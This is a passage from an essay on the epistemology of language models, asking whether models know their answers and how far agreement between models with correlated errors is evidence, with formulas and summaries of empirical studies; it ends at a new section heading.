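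A model that often guesses may still know the answers it doesn't guess, depending on how it produces them. A student who guesses whenever she forgets a date can still know the dates she remembers, because remembering and guessing are different processes. The same could be true of a model, and Fierro and colleagues cite work suggesting that researchers can separate recall from guessing inside some models. If a model used one process for both, even its true answers would be less safe, meaning that they could more easily have been false.

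A user might read a true answer from a model that knows it and still not know it herself, because the model would have sounded the same if it had been guessing. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of their models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged somewhat more often when they were wrong, but given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half. These models were less capable than the leading ones, so the figures may not apply to the leading ones. Users have better reason to believe a model's answers if it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

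### Whether training text is evidence

A model that learned the capital of Mongolia from its training text usually can't identify the source. Cappelen and Dever deny that the text counts as testimony to the model, and look for the model's evidence in its own inclination to answer. On that view, the training text only causes the answer, as a knock on the head might cause someone to believe she is Napoleon.

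A model's inability to name its source doesn't settle whether it knows something, because people forget their sources too. A woman who learned at school that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar may have forgotten the lesson, but almost everyone would agree that she knows the fact. However, she understood the lesson when she heard it and could have doubted it if her teacher had been joking. By contrast, even late in pretraining, when a model can represent what a passage is about, each update makes the next token more probable whether the passage comes from the Unicode standard or a joke article.

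A model may learn from many passages which kinds of source tend to be right. To test whether this affects what it accepts, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same invented claim, presented to one as an encyclopedia entry and to the other as satire, and later ask both a plain question about it. If only the copy that read the encyclopedia entry accepted the claim, the credibility of the text would be affecting what the model accepts, as we expect with evidence. If both accepted it equally, training would look more like a knock on the head that causes a belief without giving any reason for it.

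Text in the context is more plausibly evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models answer with high confidence and accuracy when the prompt includes relevant evidence, and with low confidence when the evidence is irrelevant. If so, the models respond to how the text relates to the question, not only to its presence.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes the difference without deciding what counts as evidence. He distinguishes between constraints that a model inherits from its training text and live ways of detecting and correcting new errors. People who wrote about the world checked and corrected one another, and some of the effects of this survive in the weights. Once training ends, however, a new fact can affect the model's answer only if something brings it into the context. Suppose a model writes "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead".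 If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, a later check can reveal a faulty reading. If the model wrote it because such figures are common in laboratory reports, the amount of lead in the sample did not influence the answer.

Reliabilists don't need to decide whether training text is evidence. They can say that training on it usually produces true beliefs, and that this is enough for those true beliefs to count as knowledge. Williamson, by contrast, identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. If a model knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, then on his view that fact is part of its evidence, even if the pages it learned from never were.

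On both positions, training is a better source of knowledge about some facts than about others. If France had a different capital, nearly everyone who wrote about it would have said so, and the model would have learned a different answer. The capital is also unlikely to have moved since training ended. Training is a worse source for a footballer's current club. Even if he hasn't moved, he could easily have transferred last month, and a model that relied on its training would still have named his old club. If the model looks up the current squad before it answers, a transfer would change its answer.

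## What agreement between models is evidence for

Suppose two models from different companies name the same club for that footballer without searching the web. Someone who had asked only one of them might feel surer of the answer after learning that the other agrees, but it is not obvious whether she should.

When two models give the same answer, one view is that their agreement confirms it, because systems built by different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. A second view is that the agreement shows only that the models had similar training. Someone who checks one model's answer against another's would then be like the man Wittgenstein imagined, who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. On a third view, agreement counts as evidence in proportion to how independent the models' errors are, so it may be strong evidence or none at all.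 The first view is then correct when the errors are completely independent, and the second when they always coincide.

### From the world to two models

A fact reaches a model's answer through several steps. For example, Unicode either includes an emoji or leaves it out. People notice or misremember this, some of them write about it, and others copy what they wrote. Developers at two companies then collect much of the same text, and each company trains its own model on it. The steps that produce the text are therefore largely the same for both models, but the training is separate.

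If many people write that they remember a seahorse emoji, the mistake enters before the fork, and both models learn from it. If one model draws an unlucky token, the mistake enters after the fork, and the other model will probably not repeat it. Agreement is good evidence against a mistake that only one model would make, but much weaker evidence against an error in the text both models learned from. For example, both may name the footballer's old club because every article they learned from was correct when it was written but is now out of date.

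Models from different companies are not fully independent even after their development diverges, because the companies do similar things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three reasons why such models might make similar errors: overlapping training data, post-training that rewards similar habits, and similar designs. A shared habit of answering yes to questions about sea creatures, for example, need not come from a false sentence in the training data. After training, two models can also give the same answer because they searched the web and quoted the same page.

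### When a second opinion adds something

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the same problem for human experts in *Experts* (2001). He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing a follower repeat it, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Goldman makes the point precisely with Bayes's rule. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two people, Xavier and Yvonne, believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is

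$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction measures how much Yvonne's agreement adds to the evidence. If she always follows Xavier, its top and bottom are both 1, and she adds nothing. She also adds nothing if she follows him 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, because the fraction is then 0.8 over 0.8. So the fact that two people sometimes disagree does not show that their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's belief alone. Yvonne's agreement adds support only if she is more likely to share Xavier's belief when it is true than when it is false.

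She might be in that position because she saw the event herself, or because she listened to Xavier's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. Judgments that are independent in this sense can still have a common cause. Two eyewitnesses to a car crash agree because they both saw it, and that is why their agreement is valuable.

*When experts disagree* (*Episteme*, 2006) objects to Goldman that the principle behind his argument is not true in general. The principle might fail when a follower has chosen carefully whom to follow. Suppose a doctor compares six colleagues' records and from then on adopts every diagnosis made by the best one. A patient who knows nothing about that colleague can learn from the doctor's agreement that he has a good record, but the doctor's later agreements add nothing. Similarly, if two companies each picked the same encyclopedia for its accuracy,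 their choice is some evidence that the encyclopedia is accurate, but it is not fresh evidence for every sentence their models take from it.

### Working out the odds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share of false claims that both accept is

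$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose each of two models accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If one model accepts a claim, that favours its truth by 9 to 1. If both accept it and their errors are independent, their agreement favours its truth by 81 to 1, because they both accept 81% of true claims and 1% of false ones. If their errors on false claims instead have a correlation of 0.5, the share of false claims they both accept is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%. If their errors on true claims are equally correlated, they both reject 5.5% of true claims and both accept 85.5%. Their agreement then favours the claim's truth by about 15.5 to 1.

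| Correlation between errors | Both accept a false claim | Both accept a true claim | Odds in favour of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 81 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 83.25% | 26 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 15.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 87.75% | 11 to 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

Even a modest correlation between models' errors removes most of the benefit of adding another model. Another model that agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9 if its errors are independent, and by about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5. If the models always err together, the odds don't change.

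Asking one model the same question many times is close to the case in the bottom row. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to hard science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least four fifths of the answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets.

These odds measure how strongly agreement favours a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a tester asks about twenty emoji, only one of which exists, so the odds against any given emoji are 19 to 1 before any model answers. If two models with an error correlation of 0.5 agree that a particular emoji exists, the probability that it does is still only about 45%.

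### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers measure dependence between models by looking at their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that a pair of models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

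The comparison with random choice exaggerates the effect of shared training. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and attributed many of these errors to tempting wrong options.

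Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and designs. We would expect this, because as developers remove the errors peculiar to each model, a larger proportion of the remaining errors will come from the training text they have in common. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, since two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

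Agreement between more accurate models can be stronger evidence even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong about 2% of true claims and 2% of false ones, with an error correlation of 0.8. If one model accepts a claim, that favours its truth by 49 to 1. If both accept it, the ratio rises to about 61 to 1. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two models with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.25. But nearly all of its strength comes from the accuracy of either model alone, and very little comes from their agreement.

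More recent measurements vary with the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found average error correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights, reading the models' verdicts from probes as well as from their answers. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted differed less, at 9.8% and 8.9%, because it also depends on how often each model errs.

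Gorbett and colleagues' results give a representationalist little reason to hope that models which give the same wrong answer represent the matter differently inside. Using probes instead of the models' own answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13% to 9%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

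Some of these shared errors look more like a habit than a belief. Gorbett and colleagues also used pairs of opposite sentences, such as the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. Two models that accept both sentences share an error, but it would be odd to say that they share a false belief about 61. They behave like two people with the same false belief when they both accept the false sentence and reject the true one. After a correction for the models' bias towards yes, they had accepted both sentences in 30% to 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset.

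### More than two models

Correlated errors matter more as the number of models grows. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $n$ opinions with an average error correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. People were more independent, scoring between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers counted as wrong if most people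 rejected them, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence.

With three or more models, the average correlation between pairs also doesn't show how often all of them fail together. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each answer four questions and get two wrong. In one version, all three miss the first question, and each misses a different one of the other three. In another, Ann and Ben miss the first question, Ann and Cy the second, Ben and Cy the third, and nobody the fourth. Every pair shares exactly one error in both versions, so the correlations are identical, but all three fail together only in the first. Chen proves the general result and finds that it matters in practice. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from their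 pairwise correlations. This figure rests on only 17 problems.

The strongest argument for trusting agreement comes from problems with many possible wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had one model write twelve solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The most common of the twelve answers was right for 11 problems. Four models from different companies each solved the problems separately, and choosing the answer this panel favoured gave the right result for 17 problems, which was every problem for which the twelve solutions included a correct one.

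Liu explains this by supposing that models that are right give the same answer, while models that are wrong often give different ones. Two models agree on a wrong answer only if they make the same mistake. Suppose the two models that are both wrong 5.5% of the time and both right 85.5% of the time each give the most tempting wrong answer, independently, in only one of every five cases where both are wrong. The chance that they agree on it is then $0.055 \times 0.2^2$, or 0.22%. If their other wrong answers never coincide, there will be nearly 400 correct agreements for each false one. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, there would be only 15.5 correct agreements for each false one.

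In Liu's tests, all the models gave the same wrong answer to none of the 30 problems, 3% of a set of graduate science questions, and 14% of a set of general questions, most of which had ten options. An average correlation measured in one subject can therefore be a poor guide to the correlation in another. Models working out a sum are more independent of each other than models recalling an emoji, which are more like people repeating what they have read.

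### Estimates and forecasts

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Averaging many estimates works well if some are too high and others too low. But the errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 such answers carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model carried about as much as 1.1 independent ones.

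All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if their answers were pulled towards about a million. This looks like a shared training prior, though a pull towards the middle can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. It accounted for only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated whenever it answered the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations do not identify the cause. The correlations could come from shared knowledge learned from similar text or from peculiarities of the questions. The models were also fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may behave differently.

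Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while those for human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single oracle with some noise.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they seem, though it may be right. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who always gave the same probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors, whether they said 50% every time or judged each probability well. A high correlation can therefore reflect how unpredictable the events were as well as a shared misconception. The models do seem to have shared some misconceptions,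 since all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and a crowd of human forecasters was considerably more accurate on the same questions.

### When leading models disagree

Leading models disagree too often to be a single oracle. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 997 claims from users of a fact-checking service to five leading systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each system could search the web and had to choose one of five verdicts from "True" to "False". The systems disagreed on 63% of the claims. On 23%, two of them gave verdicts at least two steps apart, such as "True" and "Mixed", and on 3% one chose "True" and another "False".

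These models clearly don't just repeat a shared set of answers. But most of their disagreements were by one step on the rating scale, which may reflect different interpretations of "Mostly True". The study also had no answer key, so it can't show how often the models were wrong together. Jordanov runs the fact-checking service, which has an interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough.

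Models can disagree often and still make highly correlated errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 32% of the sentences, slightly less often than the five fact-checkers, but were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Errors are less correlated if one model tends to dissent when another is wrong, but you can't tell that from a count of disagreements without knowing the right answers.

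Searching the web also changes where a shared error might come from. Two models that look up a claim can correct a mistake that both learned in training, but they can also rely on the same inaccurate page. Jordanov and colleagues tried to stop the systems from using the service's own website, but in ten of roughly 5,000 runs a system still cited the service's published verdict on the claim it was checking.

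### Common schooling

Models can share both a prior and knowledge, so correlated errors don't show that they share only a prior. Suppose two women sat in the same classroom and learned from the same textbook that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Because of their common schooling, both will give that answer before they see any further evidence, and both also know it. Text that reports the world accurately can likewise give two models the same prior and the same knowledge.

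The women's agreement may still be very weak evidence. If the textbook had misprinted the name, both would have learned the misprint, so someone who has asked one of them gains almost nothing by asking the other. The correlation between two people's errors bears mainly on how much the second person's testimony adds to the first's, which is a separate question from whether they both know something. Even two models that always make the same mistakes can share a great deal of knowledge, just as Goldman's followers can if their guru is usually right for good reasons. And if two models both guessed an answer, they share no knowledge of it, even if their errors are completely independent.

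To find out whether common training undermines a shared answer, we should ask whether the models would have answered differently if the facts had been different. They would have named a different capital of Mongolia, because the textbooks would have. GPT-5 and Claude said in 2025 that Unicode contained a seahorse emoji, which it did not, and they would presumably have said the same if it had. When models favour heads for a coin that nobody has flipped, there is no fact for their answer to depend on. For sums, the test is again whether the models would get similar ones right.

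The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar worry about his own education. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it too. Boot replies to Cohen's broader argument in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that a belief is not irrational just because upbringing caused it. That seems right, since schooling also caused the two women's belief about Mongolia. Cohen's case is more worrying because Oxford might well have taught the same view whether or not it was true, whereas a geography teacher would hardly have kept naming Ulaanbaatar if the capital had been somewhere else.

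An answer can depend on the facts in this way without being knowledge. The model described earlier says there is no seahorse emoji because it learned from a joke article that Unicode had withdrawn one. If there had been a seahorse emoji, nobody would have written the joke, and the model would probably have said there was one. Two models that had both learned from the article would agree, and their answer would depend on the facts, but both would be right by luck.

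Two models can also agree on a true answer when only one of them knows it. For example, one model might look up the footballer's current club while the other relies on its training. Their agreement is good evidence for the answer because they reached it in different ways. But the second model doesn't know the answer, because it would have named the same club even if the player had recently transferred.

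## Experiments that separate shared priors from shared knowledge

When two models agree, a researcher who wants to find out whether both know the answer has to change something and check whether they still agree. Several teams have done this by asking questions that nobody could know the answer to, rearranging the answer options, or suppressing something a model had learned.

### Questions with no right answer

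If models agreed only when they knew the answer, they would agree no more often than chance on questions with no correct answer, but models with a shared prior could still agree more often than that. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models 10,000 random 32-character strings and having them choose A, B, C or D for each, though no choice was correct.

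They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the possibility that two models simply like the same letter:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of strings for which the models choose the same letter, and $p_e$ is the share we would expect from how often each model uses each letter. Suppose two models both choose A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time, regardless of the string. They will match on about $0.49 + 3 \times 0.01$, or 52%, of the strings, but their kappa will be about 0.

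The highest kappa that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found was 0.35. Two models that use all four letters equally often would reach that value by agreeing on about 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance. A shared preference for one letter can't produce this result. Something about the individual strings, perhaps the characters they contained, must have led both models to the same choice.

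All five of their models were open models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and are well behind today's best. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) found a similar effect in leading models with a more natural task. They had 18 models from 11 companies rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the rankings with passages that people had highlighted in the same documents for their own purposes.

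Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared which 14 sentences readers and models chose from a typical document of 70. Two readers had about 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Much of this overlap came from the position and length of the sentences. With both accounted for, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two models shared 2.8 more. By this measure, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed 5.1 times as much as two readers did, and the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 about three quarters as much as it agreed with a second run of itself.

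Part of the difference came from the method. Nakayashiki and Watanabe used each model's top 14 sentences, but a random 14 from any reader who had highlighted more than 14. When they treated the models' choices the same way, the figure for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 5.1 to 3.1.

They also checked whether any two automatic methods would agree this much. Older sentence-picking programs, which don't use language models, hardly agreed with one another beyond what position and length explained. The smallest language models agreed with one another only about as much as readers did. The agreement therefore seems to come from something that capable language models share.

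It is less clear that what the models share is only a prior. Some sentences may be more important than others, and two good editors would probably choose more of the same ones than two casual readers. No model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed among themselves, which counts against the models getting better at finding what readers value. But people highlight sentences for many reasons besides importance, and the readers, unlike the models, had no instruction to follow. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe changed a model's task from ranking by importance to predicting what readers would mark, its answers under the two instructions agreed only 39% as much as two runs under the same instruction. Random strings are a cleaner test because nobody can be good at judging them.

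An older experiment, *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families write multiple-choice questions that looked answerable but were about made-up concepts. The models marked one option as correct, and other models then answered the questions. One question was which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha, according to the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith". The options included the Dance of the Solar Serpents and the Eclipse of the Twin Moons.

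On average, the answering model chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the question-writing model first invented a paragraph about the concept and based its question on it, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options, so a preference for particular letters can't explain this.

The questions contained clues to the marked option, which was often the longest, especially in questions based on a paragraph. One of those questions said that an invented property of quarks was "directly proportional" to the square of a particle's angular momentum, then asked how the property was related to energy density. The marked option repeated the phrase "directly proportional". But such clues did not seem to be enough to explain how well the models did. Three AI researchers who tried to guess the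 answers to 340 questions did much worse than the models. Choosing the option whose text a model assigned the highest probability gave the marked option for only about a third of the ordinary questions and half of those based on a paragraph.

Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B performed close to chance, while newer ones did well even without instruction training. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspected that the effect came from the pretraining text. The models may have learned how question-writers tend to write right answers, which would be knowledge about exam questions rather than about the Zorban faith.

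Denisov-Blanch and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their random strings, that the correlation between models comes from "shared inductive biases in model weights, not shared knowledge". An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some answers over others that the evidence supports equally well. Their explanation must be right for the strings, since there was nothing to know about them, but it doesn't follow that it is right for real questions. Two people asked to pick a number from one to ten may both say seven, which shows that they can agree without knowledge. That doesn't mean they agree for the same reason when they both name Paris as the capital of France.

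A tendency that decides a model's answer when it knows nothing may have little effect when it knows something. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models share a lean towards yes that adds 1 to the log-odds of that answer. If neither knows anything about the question, each says yes with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into probabilities. They then agree about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no lean. Now suppose that both know the answer is no, and that this knowledge subtracts 5 from the log-odds. Each now says yes with probability $\sigma(-4)$, or about 2%, and they agree on no 96% of the time, even though they still lean towards yes. The experiment with random strings therefore shows that models can agree without knowledge, but it does not show that their agreement never reflects knowledge.

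### Voting and the surprisingly popular answer

Even if models share many tendencies, their answers may contain some knowledge that a clever way of counting votes could extract. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this with four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions: 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts, and 100 each on general knowledge, whether everyday scenarios make sense, and events that happened after the models' training. Each model answered each question 25 times, and the researchers combined the answers in five ways.

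No method was consistently better than taking a single answer. Majority voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80% on general knowledge but lowered it from 63% to 39% on everyday scenarios. On the future events, every method stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, as we should expect if the models had no information about the outcomes. Spiro's forecasting questions were a less strict test, because the models' most extreme probabilities suggest they had seen some outcomes in training.

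On Humanity's Last Exam, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far less often than coin flips would be. Low scores are expected because the exam's makers had rejected questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. These 35 questions don't show that agreement usually points to the wrong answer, since selecting questions that models get wrong makes agreement between them look less reliable than it is in general.

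One of the five methods was the surprisingly popular rule, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017 for groups of people in which only a minority knows the answer. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

For example, suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of the group doesn't know this and says yes. These people think the answer is obvious and predict that 95% will say yes. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is

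$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92.$$

Only 80% say "yes", and 20% say "no" instead of the predicted 8%. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it.

The rule should beat a majority vote if a minority of the models' answers reflected knowledge of this kind, but not if all the answers came from a common prior, because there would then be no informed minority to find. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the rule. On general knowledge, its accuracy was within about two percentage points of a majority vote for every model.

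The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the rule did on Humanity's Last Exam. The main text reports that the rule was wrong so often that doing the opposite would have been right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports large gains. The rule was right on only 8% to 29% of the questions, within six percentage points of the models' single answers, so the paper's own figures show no large gain. With only 35 questions, each one changes the score by nearly three points, so small differences mean little.

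The rule also had little chance of working here, because each poll used only one model. All 25 answers to a question came from that model, so none drew on knowledge that the others lacked.

A group of different models might include an informed minority. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 pieces of code under review. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but their confidence was better calibrated. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to shared pretraining, which makes the models' answers less independent than the rules assume.

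Neither failure shows that the models lacked knowledge. If every model knows the answer and expects the others to know it, the right answer is no more popular than predicted, so the rule can't improve on a majority vote. The rule also can't help if no model knows the answer. It can reveal knowledge that only some members of a group have, but it is nearly useless for distinguishing shared knowledge from a shared prior.

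Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were better at predicting which answers would be popular than at predicting which were right. They suggest using predicted agreement to identify risky questions, and the later version of their paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, likewise says that agreement may be a sign that a question needs checking. Such a warning would have to depend on something besides agreement, because models also agree on questions they answer correctly, such as what the capital of France is.

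### Rearranging the options

Suppose two models both miss a multiple-choice question whose right answer is B. They may lack the same piece of knowledge, or they may both tend to avoid B. A researcher can separate these explanations by moving the right answer to C without changing the wording. If the models lack the knowledge, they should still struggle with the question. If they tend to avoid B, they should struggle with whichever questions now have B as the right answer.

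In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models from ten families on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, with the options in four rotated orders. Ali then looked for groups of questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong together. Such a group could mean that some models lacked a piece of knowledge that all the questions required.

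The main pattern was that some models were more capable than others, and the second largest followed the letters of the answer options. Ali measured how strongly each question belonged to this second pattern before and after the options moved. A question's new value correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the earlier average for questions whose answer had the same letter as its new one, but only at −0.06 to 0.16 with its own earlier value. The apparent gap in knowledge was mostly a preference for certain letters.

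Much of the pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. It therefore did well on questions whose answer was A and badly on the rest, as a model would if it knew some topics much better than others. Not all the models shared this preference. Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate whichever letter was correct.

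To reduce the effect of such habits, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four orders. The right answer then appears once at each letter, so a model that guesses with fixed letter probabilities succeeds with a probability of

$$p_A\,p_B\,p_C\,p_D \le \left(\tfrac14\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{256}.$$

A strong preference for one letter makes success even less likely. A model that chooses A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time will guess correctly in all four orders on fewer than one question in a thousand.

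After this correction, only a weak pattern remained, of borderline statistical significance. It depended largely on pairs of nearly identical models, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Those models may share knowledge gaps because they had similar training, but Ali did not test why they failed together. The result doesn't rule out knowledge gaps shared by different models, because the method could have missed them. In simulations, the method detected a second broad ability more than 90% of the time if that ability was as strong as general skill, but only about a fifth of the time if it was half as strong.

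Ali found another way to create a misleading pattern with only one model. When all the questions in a run used the same random numbers to choose tokens, the model tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together. The pattern disappeared when each answer used its own random numbers. Anyone who treats matching errors as evidence about what models know should check how the software sampled the answers.

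Changing the format can also expose a habit of saying yes. Gorbett and colleagues do this with pairs of opposite claims, although their method can't detect when two models consistently get both claims backwards. Such pairs would help explain a result in Fukui's *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026). Four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and they shared a wrong "yes" almost four times as often as a wrong "no". Fukui attributes these errors to the models' training text. Many of the errors concerned whether a script had a religious use. If the models also said yes when asked whether the same script had only secular uses, the error would look more like a habit of saying yes than a shared belief about the script.

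### Questions that only one model gets right

Another way to study what models share is to examine the questions on which they differ. If two models share everything that determines whether they answer correctly, we should be able to predict one model's success as well from the other's activations as from its own. But if each model has learned some facts that the other hasn't, its own activations should give better predictions.

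Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model questions about facts and mathematics and recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it answered. They then trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations, and others used a different model's activations for the same question.

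At first, a model's own activations seemed to have no consistent advantage over another model's for predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose Llama and Gemma both know the capital of Mongolia. A probe that detects from Gemma's activations that Gemma will answer correctly will usually be right about Llama too, even though it has detected nothing specific to Llama.

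Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes using a model's own activations now did better than probes using another model's, for all three models. A probe's score was how often it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma on a set of trivia questions, the best probe using another model's activations scored about 0.50, and the one using Gemma's own scored about 0.53.

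On factual questions, probes that used the model's own activations closed an average of about 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit with the model retrieving facts from its weights as it processes the question. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, showed a similar advantage on two of the three sets of factual questions.

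In mathematics, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure largely determines its difficulty, so any model's activations can reveal how difficult it is. The models could still share knowledge of mathematics, and not only a prior about it. Two students who both understand algebra will find many of the same problems difficult, so a teacher could predict one student's mistakes from the other's even if neither was guessing.

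The factual result is some evidence that models from different companies do not all rely on one common stock of answers. It is much weaker evidence about why they agree, because the test leaves out every question that both models answered correctly. Each model may have learned those facts separately, or both may have learned them from copies of the same page. The differences were also small, and the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the models' answers would change.

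### Removing what a model knows

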